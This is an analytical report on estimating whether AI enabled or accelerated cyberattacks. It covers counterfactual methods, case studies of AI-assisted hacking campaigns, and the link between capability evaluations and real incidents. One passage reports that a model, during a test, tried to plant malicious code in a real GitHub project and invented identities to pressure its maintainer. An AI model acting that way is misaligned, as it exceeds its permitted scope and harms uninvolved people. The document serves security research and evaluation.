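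A stronger design adds a comparison group that the new model shouldn't affect. Suppose a model is good at writing exploits for web software but useless for stealing physical bank cards, and that after its release monthly web attacks rise from 100 to 160 while card thefts rise from 100 to 120. If web attacks would also have risen to 120 without the model, then the model accounts for 40 of the 160, or 25%. This estimate assumes that the two crimes would otherwise have followed the same trend. An analyst can check whether they did so in the years before the release, but a new flaw in web software in the same month as the release would still invalidate the comparison.

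Release dates are also an imprecise guide to when a model could start to affect attacks, because attackers need time to learn what it can do and companies often release it first to selected customers. If defenders use the same model to repair flaws, the number of attacks might not change even though the model helped attackers a great deal.

### Outages, suspensions and bans

An outage takes AI away from people who have already learned to use it. If a provider's service fails for a day because of a faulty server, the timing should be unrelated to attackers' plans, so researchers could compare attacks on that day with attacks on similar days. They would have to assume that the outage didn't also affect victims or defenders, many of whom use the same service.

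Suppose there are normally 100 attacks a day, but 70 on the day of the outage, 120 the day after and 100 a day from then on. Thirty attacks are missing on the first day, and 20 of them seem to turn up on the second. Those 20 attackers may simply have waited for the model to come back, so we can't conclude that AI enabled ten attacks and accelerated 20. If the model had never come back, some of the 20 might have done the work by hand and others might have given up. A short outage shows how many attackers wanted to use the model that day, but not what they would do without it for three months.

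Attackers can also switch to another provider during an outage, so the drop in attacks may understate how much they need AI. Researchers would need to know when the attacker acted, because victims often discover a break-in weeks later. A one-day effect would also disappear in monthly counts.

A longer suspension gives attackers less reason to wait. ITPro reports one in 2026, when Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models were withdrawn over fears that people could get round their safeguards. American export controls on the two models lasted three weeks. This suspension probably wouldn't reveal much about whether attackers depend on AI, because Fable had been out for only a few days and Anthropic had limited Mythos to approved partners. If hardly any attackers were using the two models, removing them wouldn't reduce attacks, even if attackers depended on other models.

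Bans on individual accounts affect people who were using AI for attacks. A researcher could compare banned attackers' later activity with that of similar attackers who kept their accounts. The comparison works only if the two groups would otherwise have behaved alike. They might not have, because providers tend to ban the people who seem most dangerous, and those people might remain more active than others even after losing AI.

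An AI provider that has flagged more accounts than its staff can review in a day could review them in random order. For a few days, some attackers would have lost their accounts and others would not, for reasons unrelated to their skill or plans, so researchers could compare two similar groups. The provider would not have to let anyone continue for longer than its backlog already required. It would have to review urgent cases first and leave them out of the comparison. Researchers would also have to assume that banned attackers did not open new accounts.

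The main obstacle is finding out what attackers do after they are banned. The AI provider knows what they asked its model but can no longer see their activity. Security companies see attacks on their clients but seldom know which AI account was behind them. Aguirre and colleagues recommend that AI developers and the people who track attackers build a shared database linking misuse of AI to malicious activity. Researchers could use it to check whether the attacks stopped, slowed down or continued as before.

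## Combining the evidence into one judgement

By now the analyst has a comparison, an account of what the AI did, several signs and perhaps a baseline. If she simply declares that AI enabled or accelerated the attack, she hides how sure she is and leaves out the possibility of a smaller attack. It is better to divide 100% among four things that might have happened without AI:

- the same attack at about the same time
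- the same attack later, but within the stated period
- a smaller attack within that period
- no attack within that period

Suppose an analyst doesn't know whether the freight company's thief was the novice or the expert. She sets a period of three months and gives the four outcomes probabilities of 5%, 35%, 10% and 50%. (These figures are invented.) An insurer can use them to estimate how much of the loss is due to AI. If the smaller attack would have cost a tenth as much, there is a 50% chance that AI accounts for the whole loss and a 10% chance that it accounts for nine-tenths, so on average it accounts for 59%. A police force that counts thefts of any size needs only the 50% chance that no theft would have happened in that period without AI.

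AI enabled the attack if it would not have happened without AI, and accelerated it if it would have happened later. If the analyst has defined the attack by its size, AI also counts as enabling it when the attack would have been smaller without AI. Even if the attack would have happened at about the same time, AI may have sped up the work, because the gang might have needed more people to keep to its schedule without it.

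### Tests for a single case

Historians and political scientists also have to explain events that happen only once, such as a revolution. One of their methods, process tracing, tests rival explanations against detailed evidence of how the event unfolded.

A *hoop test* is a check for something that must be true if an explanation is right. Failing the test rules the explanation out, but passing it proves little. If AI enabled the freight company theft, for example, the thief must have used AI before he took the records. If he first used a chatbot a week later, to write the ransom note, AI can't have enabled the theft. But the novice and the expert would both pass this test.

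A *smoking-gun test* looks for evidence that would be very hard to explain any other way. BetterEvaluation, an online guide to evaluation methods, traces the name to a murder suspect found holding a recently fired gun. Passing the test strongly supports an explanation, while failing weakens it without ruling it out. Suppose the novice's files show that he spent three weeks failing to find the customer records, even with a search engine and a friend's help. He then asked a model and copied the records within the hour by following its answer. That would nearly prove that he needed AI to get the records within those weeks. But most novices would ask the model on the first evening, so the lack of such a history is only weak evidence that he didn't need AI.

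Invented figures show the difference. Suppose the thief used AI beforehand in 99% of the thefts that AI enabled (the missing 1% allows for wrong dates) and in 70% of other AI-assisted thefts. Finding earlier use multiplies the odds that AI enabled the theft by 99/70, or about 1.4. Finding no earlier use divides them by 30. For the smoking gun, suppose weeks of failure followed by sudden success with AI appear in 10% of enabled thefts and 0.5% of the others. Finding that pattern multiplies the odds by 20, while finding that it is absent reduces them by only about 10%.

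A hoop test is this powerful only if the records are complete. Investigators whose records come from one AI company can easily miss a fifth of earlier AI use. In that case, finding no earlier use roughly halves the odds instead of dividing them by 30.

Evidence that both confirms one explanation and rules out its rivals is rarely available, according to BetterEvaluation. In a cyberattack, such evidence might be a complete record of an attacker who lost all access to AI halfway through, tried everything else for months and got no further until he regained access.

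### Multiplying the signals

Most signs of AI's influence are far from conclusive, so the analyst has to combine several. She starts with the prior odds, which are the odds she would give that AI enabled the attack before looking at the details of the case. She then multiplies them by a *likelihood ratio* for each sign, which is the probability of seeing that sign if AI enabled the attack divided by the probability of seeing it if AI didn't.

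Suppose she starts with even odds, 1 to 1. The attacker seems unskilled, which merits a ratio of 3. He shows no sign of having used the method before, which merits 2, and he worked unusually fast, which merits another 2. The odds become 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 to 1, a probability of 12/13, or 92%. (These ratios are invented, as are the other figures in this example.)

This calculation assumes that each signal adds information the others don't contain. But if the attacker recently changed his online name, investigators may know almost nothing about him, and that alone could make him seem both unskilled and new to the method.

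Suppose AI enabled 100 attacks and didn't enable another 100. The attacker seems unskilled in 60 of the enabled attacks and 20 of the others, a ratio of 3, and seems new to the method in 60 and 30, a ratio of 2. If the two signals were independent within each group, both would appear in 36 enabled attacks and 6 others, a ratio of 6. But if every attacker who seems unskilled also seems new to the method, both signals appear in 60 and 20. The ratio is still 3, so the second signal adds no evidence to the first.

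With this correction, the final odds are 3 × 2 = 6 to 1, or 86%. The prior makes a larger difference:

| Prior odds that AI enabled the attack | All three signals independent | Skill and experience rest on the same thin record |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 12 to 1 (92%) | 6 to 1 (86%) |
| 1 to 4 | 3 to 1 (75%) | 1.5 to 1 (60%) |

The same three observations can therefore support anything from 60% to 92%. Raising the prior from 1-to-4 odds to even odds has the same effect as finding two more independent signals, each with a likelihood ratio of 2. Few new signals are that strong. One with a ratio of 1.3 would raise the 60% estimate only to 66%, and it might add nothing if it came from the same limited record. The analyst will usually learn more by checking her prior and tracing each signal to its source than by looking for a fourth signal.

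The analyst should take her prior from the most relevant baseline, such as a trial or a risk model. If the baseline describes novices, it already accounts for low skill, so she shouldn't count the attacker's low skill again as a signal. Published incidents make a poor prior because publishers tend to choose striking cases. If two priors are equally defensible, she should report the result for each.

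She can update all four outcomes in a similar way. Suppose she starts with 20% for the same attack at the same time, 30% for a later one, 20% for a smaller one and 30% for none. She then learns that the attacker couldn't repair a tool when the AI's version failed. She thinks this had a 10% chance if he could have kept to his schedule without AI, 20% if he would have been late, and 40% in each of the other two cases. Multiplying each starting probability by the matching chance gives 2%, 6%, 8% and 12%. Dividing each by their total of 28% gives new probabilities of 7%, 21%, 29% and 43%.

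### GTG-50029: a lone hacktivist

Two cases from Anthropic's September 2026 report show how this works with real evidence. Both compare what happened with what the same attackers could have done without any AI, but with their search engines, public hacking tools and colleagues. The cut-off is the end of January 2027, about a year after each campaign began.

GTG-50029 is Anthropic's name for the hacktivist who targeted 42 organisations and got into at least 14. The targets were European political parties, media outlets, think tanks and companies that supply their software. According to Clubic's *Un hacker français a utilisé Claude pour pirater des dizaines d'organisations*, most were in France and leaned to the far right, and the campaign ran from February to the summer.

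Anthropic reports that the hacktivist used Claude to develop and debug an exploit for a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, a program that runs many websites. The exploit worked against at least four sites. The hacktivist also took about 140,000 records, some of which included people's political opinions, from a campaign-management platform that had left a search function exposed. A search engine built for the campaign combined tens of millions of rows of stolen data from many sources and let users look up people linked to the targeted movement by name.

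The claim that one person did all this is partly an inference, because several people can share an account or a set of stolen keys, and an AI company sees only the requests. Clubic reports that technical evidence gathered by Anthropic suggests a link between the hacktivist and Fafwatch, a site that lists far-right TikTok accounts. If that link is real, the hacktivist may have had helpers who never used Claude.

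The WordPress flaw doesn't prove that Claude enabled the campaign. Anthropic says that Claude helped turn the flaw into a working exploit, but doesn't say who found it. People working alone do find such flaws. In March 2026, one researcher reported a flaw in a WordPress add-on that let outsiders create administrator accounts, and earned $1,950 for it, according to Wordfence's *15,000 WordPress Sites Affected by Administrator Account Creation Vulnerability* (2026). The comparison is imperfect because an add-on usually gets less scrutiny than WordPress itself, and the researcher may have used AI too. The exploit also explains only part of the campaign. If the four sites belonged to four of the 14 organisations, and the hacktivist had no other way into them, a campaign without the exploit would still include the other ten organisations.

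Some of the evidence suggests that the hacktivist had real skill. The hacktivist built a program that searched public software packages for exposed AI keys, and Anthropic says the campaign ran for a month entirely on stolen keys. Anthropic doesn't say whether an AI wrote that program, whether the hacktivist had broken into systems before, how many hours were spent on each victim, or whether breaching one supplier gave access to several of the 14 organisations.

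The founder of the magazine Frontières, one of the victims, told the press that he had found no evidence that its subscriber or payment data had been compromised, Clubic reports. That doesn't contradict Anthropic's count, because an attacker can break into a website without reaching its subscriber list.

Prior odds of between 1 to 1 and 4 to 1 seem reasonable for the claim that this person would have got into fewer than 14 of the organisations without AI. Many small political groups have poorly protected websites, but 14 break-ins in a year is a lot for one person. The custom software and the volume of data processed suggest more work than one person could easily have done by hand. Both signals depend on the attacker having worked alone, so they should share a single likelihood ratio of perhaps 3 to 5. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives odds of between 3 to 1 and 20 to 1, or a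 probability of 75% to 95%, though these figures are judgements rather than measurements.

In most of those cases, the attacker would probably still have run a campaign without AI, but a smaller one. The hacktivist had a political motive that didn't depend on AI and could have exploited at least the easiest targets with public tools.

The answer would be very different if Claude alone were removed. The hacktivist's software already compared findings from several models. *Comment un hacker a constitué un gigantesque fichier de sympathisants d'extrême droite* (Paquette, 2026) describes what appears to be the same case and reports that the hacker also used at least one Chinese AI. With other models available, the hacktivist might have carried out much the same campaign on a similar schedule.

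### GTG-20006: an established espionage group

GTG-20006 is the Russian espionage operation whose AI agents rebuilt its malware whenever security products detected it. Anthropic says the group used AI at every stage, from researching targets to sorting hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. Anthropic identified more than 20 organisations in the group's plans, reconnaissance and live operations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. The group stole mail from at least eight organisations, including a national prosecutor's office and a military education institute. Those thefts are a better outcome to judge than the full list of targets, because the group may only have planned to attack some of them.

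The group's identity is a well-supported inference. Anthropic says its attribution is "consistent with public reporting" that links the group to Midnight Blizzard, which the American and British governments identify as part of Russia's foreign intelligence service. Microsoft (2026) investigated the group's hotel Wi-Fi attacks and also attributes them to a part of Midnight Blizzard, but it thanks Anthropic and OpenAI for their help, so its agreement isn't fully independent. Reuters' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) calls the campaign "suspected Russia-linked".

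Unlike the hacktivist, this group has a known history to compare with this attack. It stole the mail mainly through a form of phishing that tricks people into approving an attacker's login on a genuine sign-in page. Microsoft dates Midnight Blizzard's use of this method to August 2024, 18 months before the AI-assisted operations that Microsoft traces to February 2026. Microsoft also says the technique "does not appear fundamentally novel".

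The claim that AI enabled Midnight Blizzard to use this method therefore probably fails a hoop test. The narrower claim that AI enabled the theft of mail from eight organisations within a year isn't ruled out, because the group may previously have managed fewer. The group's history is also limited as evidence, because a different part of Midnight Blizzard ran at least some of the earlier operations and Microsoft doesn't say that they were done without AI.

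The automated rebuilding, though the most striking part of the case, may have mattered little to these thefts, because it kept malware hidden on victims' computers, whereas the group got into cloud mail accounts through phishing. To judge the malware attacks, an analyst would need to know how many victims the group infected with a rebuilt version after security products had caught the previous one.

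She would also need to know how long rebuilding used to take. *COLDRIVER Re-Tools in Four Days*, a post by a Google threat analyst, gives a rough idea from another Russian state group, which deployed a completely new set of malware four days after Google exposed its old one in May 2025. The group may have had the replacement ready or used AI to write it, and it quickly abandoned one cumbersome part. Even so, if a state group can replace its tools in four days, automation may save it days rather than months each time. Anthropic gives no rebuilding times for GTG-20006, with or without AI.

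A state service can usually find more staff, so it seems reasonable to start with odds of between 1 to 3 and 1 to 1 that it would have fallen short of eight organisations without AI. Its history with the same method makes a shortfall less likely, which multiplies the odds by between 1/2 and 2/3. The result is between 1 to 6 and 2 to 3, or about 15% to 40%. The use of AI at every stage hardly changes the odds, because the service could have delegated work it was able to do itself.

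### The two judgements side by side

The table divides each judgement among the four outcomes. The ranges are again rough judgements, and the final figures for any one case have to add up to 100%.

| Without AI, by the end of January 2027 | GTG-50029: access to at least 14 organisations | GTG-20006: mail stolen from at least eight organisations |
|---|---|---|
| Same attack at about the same time | 0–5% | 25–45% |
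| Same attack, later | 5–20% | 25–45% |
| Smaller attack | 50–75% | 15–35% |
| No attack | 10–30% | 0–5% |

AI probably enabled the hacktivist's campaign at the size it reached, but the chance that the hacktivist needed AI to run any campaign at all is only 10% to 30%. For the Russian group, AI is more likely to have saved time or staff than to have enabled the mail theft. Even if the group would have stolen the mail on the same dates without AI, it would probably have needed more people.

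Knowing what the hacktivist had broken into before using AI would most change the judgement on GTG-50029. If investigators found a dozen similar break-ins done by hand, and we assume such a history is a tenth as likely for someone who needed AI as for someone who didn't, the probability that the hacktivist needed AI would fall from between 75% and 95% to between 23% and 67%. For GTG-20006, the most useful fact would be how many organisations the same team stole mail from in the year before February 2026. A smaller attack becomes unlikely if the team stole from eight or more with the same staff, but becomes the most likely outcome if it stole from two.

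### Wording the finding

Readers can easily misunderstand a careful estimate if its wording is ambiguous. Anthropic says that most of the operations in its report "were enabled by AI via direct execution or orchestration". This describes how the attackers used AI, but readers could take it to mean that most of the operations wouldn't have happened without AI.

Press reports can add errors. Anthropic calls the hacktivist's search engine a case of "AI-assisted software engineering" applied to an attack on privacy. Clubic's French translation quotes the company as calling it an attack "rendue possible" (made possible) by AI, which turns a statement about assistance into a claim that AI enabled the attack. CyberScoop says the Russian campaign "hit" more than 20 organisations, but Anthropic's count includes some that appeared only in the group's plans.

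A finding should state the full comparison, including the outcome and the cut-off date. It should give the probability as a number, because people interpret words like "likely" differently. It should also say how good the evidence is, since an estimate of 80% can rest on a complete set of files or on one company's summary.

The finding should give separate confidence levels for the use of AI, the attacker's identity and whether the attack would have been possible without AI. The executive summary of Anthropic's 2025 report on GTG-1002 calls the attackers "a Chinese state-sponsored group", and it would have been more useful with a confidence level for that attribution.

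Microsoft is more careful about one of the Russian group's programs. It says the consistent style and detailed comments in the code suggest that the author "might have leveraged AI-assisted code generation". This tells the reader what Microsoft saw, what it inferred and how confident it is. Microsoft also says it is still investigating how the group first got into the hotel networks, so nobody can yet say whether AI helped with that step.

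The finding should include the strongest alternative explanations, such as an unseen accomplice or a shared supplier, and what the publisher couldn't see. Anthropic does this well in its section on propaganda campaigns, where it explains that it can't see an operation after it goes live and relies on outside research for what happens next. For a cyberattack, the finding should likewise mention that the publisher may not have seen work done by hand, with other models or inside the victim's network.

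A finding on the hacktivist might read:

> We estimate a 75–95% chance that, with search engines and public hacking tools but no AI of any kind, this person would have got into fewer than 14 of the 42 organisations by the end of January 2027. They would most likely still have run a campaign, but a smaller one. Our confidence is low because we have no record of the person's earlier break-ins. The person may also have had helpers, or reached several victims through one supplier. Our evidence comes mainly from one AI company, which could not see work done by hand or with other companies' models.

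The finding on the Russian group should give the 15–40% estimate for the mail thefts and make clear that the estimate excludes the malware and hotel Wi-Fi attacks. It should also mention that the group's earlier phishing may have involved AI.

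## Checking capability evaluations against real incidents

Developers and governments use capability evaluations to decide how to release a model, so they want to know whether models with higher scores lead to more harm. To find out, they would need judgements about many incidents, accurate enough to show whether AI enabled more attacks as models improved.

The reasoning behind an evaluation is that a high score on capture-the-flag exercises or simulated networks predicts that the model will give attackers uplift, and that uplift predicts more or worse attacks. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) calls capture-the-flag tests and similar exercises "invaluable" for judging, among other things, whether a model can create new or expert-level attacks. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026), a review of such tests, treats their scores as evidence of capability but not as an estimate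 of how likely real incidents are.

Researchers can test whether a model's score translates into uplift by running a trial with human participants, though RAND's trial produced mostly inconclusive estimates. A simulated network without defenders can make a model look more dangerous than it is. Tests can also understate the risk, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), for instance when an AI working alone fails at something a person could easily handle.

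In April 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Claude Mythos Preview on Cooling Tower, a simulated network that includes industrial equipment. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the model got stuck in the ordinary office computers, so its failure reveals little about how well it could attack the industrial equipment. An attacker who could get the model past the office computers might gain more from it than its score suggests.

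Analysts can test whether uplift leads to harm only by studying real attacks. But incident records include both attacks that AI enabled and attacks that would have happened without it, so analysts have to separate the two.

### A doubling that looks like a 43% rise

Suppose analysts recognise 60% of the incidents that AI enabled and wrongly flag 20% of the others as AI-enabled. All the figures in this example are invented.

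| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted incidents | 100 | 120 |
| Incidents that AI enabled | 20 | 40 |
| Enabled incidents that analysts recognise | 12 | 24 |
| Other incidents that analysts wrongly flag | 16 | 16 |
| Total that analysts report as enabled | 28 | 40 |

The number of attacks that AI enabled has doubled, but the reported number has risen by only 43% because it includes 16 wrong flags in each year. An evaluator who had correctly predicted a doubling would conclude from the reported number that her test had exaggerated the danger.

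If we know how often the analysts make each kind of mistake, we can correct the count. They would flag 20% of all incidents even if AI had enabled none of them. Each enabled incident raises the expected count by a further 0.4, because analysts flag it 60% of the time instead of 20%. So:

Enabled incidents = (reported number − 0.2 × all incidents) ÷ (0.6 − 0.2)

This gives (28 − 20) ÷ 0.4 = 20 for the first year and (40 − 24) ÷ 0.4 = 40 for the second.

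The correction is very sensitive to the error rates. Suppose we still assume that analysts recognise 60% of enabled incidents, but we aren't sure how many of the others they wrongly flag:

| Assumed share of other incidents wrongly flagged | Enabled, first year | Enabled, second year | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 36 | 56 | 56% |
| 20% | 20 | 40 | 100% |
| 25% | 9 | 29 | 233% |

The same two reported numbers could therefore mean that enabled attacks rose by half or more than tripled. To find out which, we would have to test the analysts on incidents where we already knew whether AI had been necessary, and we don't know that for any real incident. Checking whether analysts agree doesn't solve the problem, because two analysts who read the same company's report and both assume that unskilled attackers need AI will make the same mistakes.

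The error rates can also change. Suppose that AI enabled only 20 of the 120 incidents in the second year, the same number as before, but a year of alarming news made analysts more likely to blame AI. If they correctly flag 12 of those 20 and now wrongly flag 28% of the other 100, they report 40 AI-enabled incidents, the same number they would report if the true number had doubled and their error rates had stayed the same.

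### What incident records leave out

Even perfect analysts could judge only the incidents they knew about. The public record favours striking cases, and it contains few failed attempts and no attacks that went unnoticed. Suppose an evaluation predicts that a new model will double attackers' success rate from 5% to 10%, and successful attacks then rise from 50 to 100 a year. If attackers made 1,000 attempts in both years, the prediction was right. If they made 2,000 in the second year, their success rate didn't change, and the model may only have helped them try more often. Analysts can't tell which happened from the number of successful attacks alone.

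An evaluator also has to match each incident to the model she tested, but most incident reports don't name a model, and even a name may not identify the version. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, describes confusion between two versions of Mythos Preview. Some benchmark results came from an early internal version that was about as good as OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at cyber tasks. The version that Anthropic gave its partners in April was much stronger. If an incident report mentioned only "Mythos Preview", the evaluator couldn't tell which version the attacker had used.

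Official statements about a cyberattack may provide little detail. In late November 2026, an attack disrupted online services at Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits and pensions. *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says* (Martin, 2026) reports that Prime Minister Andy Burnham called the attack AI-enabled based on "the speed and nature of the activity". He didn't describe what the AI had done, or whether it had assisted human hackers or run the attack itself, so nobody can compare the incident with a model's test score.

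Shortly before, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. According to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears*, the NCSC said that the attackers exploited familiar weaknesses and that their tools gave them no abilities ordinary attackers lacked. The attacks had become faster, cheaper and more persistent. In the same month, OpenAI had announced its first model with a Critical rating for cybersecurity. The rise might be connected to that model, or it might equally have come from better software for directing older models.

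Safeguards make it harder to compare evaluations with real incidents. Evaluators often switch them off to find the most dangerous things a model can do, while most attackers have to use the version that refuses some requests. If a company releases a more capable model with better safeguards, the model's test score can rise even though attackers get less help from it.

Attackers also need time to adopt a model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes a February 2026 estimate that the length of cyber tasks models could reliably complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. If, for illustration, attackers took six months to adopt a new model, the models in the laboratory would by then handle tasks about 2.4 times as long at that rate. An evaluator could allow for this by comparing incidents with scores from six months earlier. But if she tries several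 delays and keeps the one that fits best, she can make almost any two rising trends match.

Defences also change, partly because defenders use the same models. Epoch AI counted serious software flaws recorded by 21 organisations and found 142% more in April 2026 and 262% more in May than the 2025 level. The increase coincided with the release of Mythos Preview to companies that used it to secure their software. Attackers can't use a flaw once customers have installed the fix, so a model with a high score could reduce the number of attacks.

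This jump doesn't show how much better the model was at finding flaws, either. Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in credits for using its models, so Epoch AI suggests that companies may have found more flaws because they searched more. Earlier models might have found many of them with the same budget. If researchers can't settle this from defenders' published results, it will be much harder to settle for attackers, who hide theirs.

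### The UK's simulated networks and Claude Mythos

AISI's results for Mythos Preview illustrate these problems. AISI tested the model on a simulated company network called The Last Ones. An attack on the network takes 32 steps, from first looking around to controlling all of it, and AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

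In May, AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished in 6 of 10 attempts. With so few attempts, a gap of three or more would appear about a quarter of the time even if both versions had a 45% chance of finishing in each attempt. But the newer version probably was better, because it also solved Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts, and no model had solved it before.

In September, Anthropic reported finding no malicious cyber activity on its Fable or Mythos models in cases that ran up to August. The only misuse of these models in its report was a case of illicit distillation, in which someone uses one model's answers to train another.

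Anthropic had limited the Mythos models to selected organisations, so few attackers could use them. The company also says that its safeguards greatly reduce Mythos's ability to do harmful cyber tasks. These restrictions could explain why a model that could take over a company's network had existed for months without any reported misuse, so the lack of reports is weak evidence that AISI had exaggerated the danger.

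A calculation shows how little the absence of misuse tells us. Suppose that, with access so limited, Anthropic had a 5% chance of finding misuse by August if Mythos gives attackers a lot of uplift, and a 2% chance if it gives them little. Finding none multiplies the odds of high uplift by 95/98, or 0.97, so it hardly matters. If anyone could have used the model without safeguards, the chances might have been 90% and 30%. Finding none would then have multiplied the odds by 10/70, or one-seventh. (All four percentages are invented.)

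AISI's claim was also narrower than the sceptic's version of it. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own once someone had given it access. The simulation had no active defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. Anthropic's finding concerns what attackers did with the model, so it doesn't contradict AISI's claim about what the model could do when AISI directed it.

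Finding no misuse doesn't confirm the evaluation either. We would expect the same result if Mythos were extremely dangerous and Anthropic had kept it away from attackers, or if it were little better than the models attackers already had. The finding also doesn't prove that the restrictions worked, since Anthropic may have missed some misuse.

Epoch AI describes a similar argument from sceptics, who pointed out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks but that its launch didn't lead to a catastrophe. Part of the apparent match came from results for the weaker version of Mythos Preview and from tests that were too easy to separate the models. A catastrophe is also a very high bar, since GPT-5.5 could have enabled hundreds of ordinary thefts without causing one.

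AISI has since built harder tests. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes one, a network with no deliberately planted route for an attacker, which both models took over in every completed run. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, counts 12 such runs for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 for GPT-6 Astra. Since both models have perfect scores, this test can't predict which would lead to more attacks.

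The test had other limits. A configuration error let the models start further inside the network than AISI intended. Help Net Security adds that the network had automated protection but no security team to respond. Peter Haigh of the NCSC warned that the result doesn't prove AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. But he also thought the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

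AISI lists several barriers between such a result and a real attack. The attacker has to deal with safeguards and monitoring, get into the victim's network, and avoid or outpace its defenders. Suppose, using invented figures, that the chances of overcoming these barriers are 20%, 30% and 40%, and that a model then completes the attack half the time. The overall chance of success is 1.2%. A new model that always completes the attack doubles this to 2.4%, but if its safeguards let through only half as many attackers, the 20% becomes 10% and the overall chance returns to 1.2%. The evaluation would have measured the model's improvement correctly, but the improvement wouldn't be visible in incident data.

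### What incidents can still test

One well-documented incident can show that attackers have used a capability. In 2025, Rodriguez and colleagues judged that the model they tested, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, couldn't carry out an attack from start to finish or give much help with a high-impact one. By September, GTG-1002 was using Claude for most stages of its espionage. A reassuring result for one model can therefore soon be a poor guide to what attackers can do with AI, even if it was right about that model. Finding no such incident would have been much weaker evidence that attackers weren't using the capability, because they might have used it without anyone noticing.

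Incidents can also show whether evaluations test the right tasks. Rodriguez and colleagues found that evaluations concentrated on exploiting software flaws and often neglected how attackers avoid detection and keep their access to a network. The Russian espionage group GTG-20006 later used AI to automate both, rebuilding malware that had been detected and registering its own devices in victims' systems to keep access. Testing only exploitation would have missed much of what this group used AI for. But attackers also delegate dull work they could easily do themselves, so the stages they delegate most aren't necessarily the ones where AI helps them most.

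A third use is to compare how models fail in tests and in real attacks. In the 2025 tests, Gemini often made small errors in commands, fell back on generic strategies or got stuck trying minor variations of the same idea. Researchers could look for these failures in attackers' recovered files. The FortiGate attacker, for instance, struggled when a victim's network differed from the AI's plan. If attackers' models keep failing in ways that never appear in tests, the tests probably leave out complications found in real attacks. Attackers may have gained a real advantage if their models stop making errors that used to be common, even if the number of incidents hasn't changed.

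Accidents during evaluations, together with the successful break-in at Hugging Face, can help show how well skills from simulations carry over to real targets. In July 2026, Mythos 5 was supposed to retrieve protected information from a simulated network. After its early attempts failed, it tried unsuccessfully to get malicious code into a real project on the software-sharing site GitHub and invented identities to pressure its maintainer, as Kumari recounts in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. No attacker was using the model, so this wasn't an AI-assisted incident and can't show uplift to a person. But the investigators knew which model it was, knew its general-release safeguards were off and had a record of what it did.

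### Predictions from the cost of each stage

Rodriguez and colleagues' framework gives more detailed predictions. To find out which stages of an attack take the most time and money, they asked ten security experts at Google to study 13 major attacks since 2010, including the WannaCry ransomware and the data theft from the credit agency Equifax. For each stage, the experts estimated how many working days and how much money a typical Google security expert would need to repeat it without AI. A second expert then reviewed or commented on each set of estimates.

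The researchers converted the working days into money and called a stage a bottleneck if it accounted for at least 10% of an attack's total cost.

| Stage | Average share of cost | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck |
|---|---|---|
| Weaponisation | 36% | 9 |
| Reconnaissance | 19% | 7 |
| Actions on objectives | 18% | 5 |
| Exploitation | 10% | 4 |
| Delivery | 8% | 4 |
| Command and control | 6% | 3 |
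| Installation | 3% | 2 |

By these averages, a model that halved the cost of weaponisation would cut the cost of an attack by 18%, while one that halved the cost of installation would cut it by less than 2%. Even if weaponisation were free, 64% of the cost would remain. If cost limits the number of attacks, a model that is good at preparing malicious tools should increase that number more than one that is equally good at installation. It should also have a larger effect on attacks that need custom tools than on those that begin with a stolen password.

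The experts found that costs were spread more evenly across the stages of major data breaches than across those of other attacks. So a model that helps with only one stage should change the number of data breaches less than the number of attacks with a single large bottleneck. This prediction is easier to test than one about all cyberattacks, because a general rise in crime or in reporting would affect both groups. It could still fail for another reason, such as a new defence against only one group.

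Scores for separate skills can make the predictions more specific. Gemini succeeded in 40% of attempts at avoiding detection and similar tasks, 30% at developing malware, 11% at gathering information and 6% at exploiting flaws. The paper gives its total as both 11 and 12 of the 50 challenges. These results are far out of date, but evaluators could repeat the tests with a current model and publish their predictions for each stage before the incidents occur. This would stop them from choosing whichever pattern fit afterward.

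The cost estimates have their own weaknesses. They assume a Google expert is repeating some of the most damaging attacks in history, whereas a common criminal may buy his tools and spend almost nothing on weaponisation. A novice may be unable to complete a stage at any price. One attack can also distort an average. The experts' average cost for actions on objectives is $525,000, but only $16,500 without the SolarWinds espionage campaign. Attackers may also use the money they save to go after better-defended victims, so the number of attacks might not rise.

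### Linking AI records to attacks

The shared database that Aguirre and colleagues propose could show which version of a model an attacker used, which requests it refused and how many of the attacker's attempts failed. Evaluators could then compare a model's score with what people had done with that model, rather than with crime in general.

The database would take a lot of staff time, because someone would have to match accounts to attacks and check the matches. It would also contain private conversations and information that victims want to keep secret. Aguirre and colleagues want it to be widely accessible, but attackers could use a detailed public version to learn what providers detect. Removing the details would reduce that risk but make it harder for outsiders to check the matches.

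Attackers who run open-weight models on their own machines would still be missing from the data. The companies that look hardest for misuse might also appear to have the most dangerous models. In a made-up example, two companies each have 100 attackers among their users, and one finds 80 while the other finds 20. The first company's model would appear in four times as many incidents. Even if investigators matched an account to an attack perfectly, they would learn what the AI did but not what the attacker would have done without it.

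### Standard reporting fields

Investigators could make incidents easier to compare by recording the same facts about each one:

- the exact version of the model, the dates of use and the safeguards in place
- the stages in which the attacker used AI, and what the AI failed to do
- the number of organisations the attacker tried to enter, and how many attempts succeeded
- the evidence for each of these facts
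- the comparison without AI, with a probability for each possible outcome

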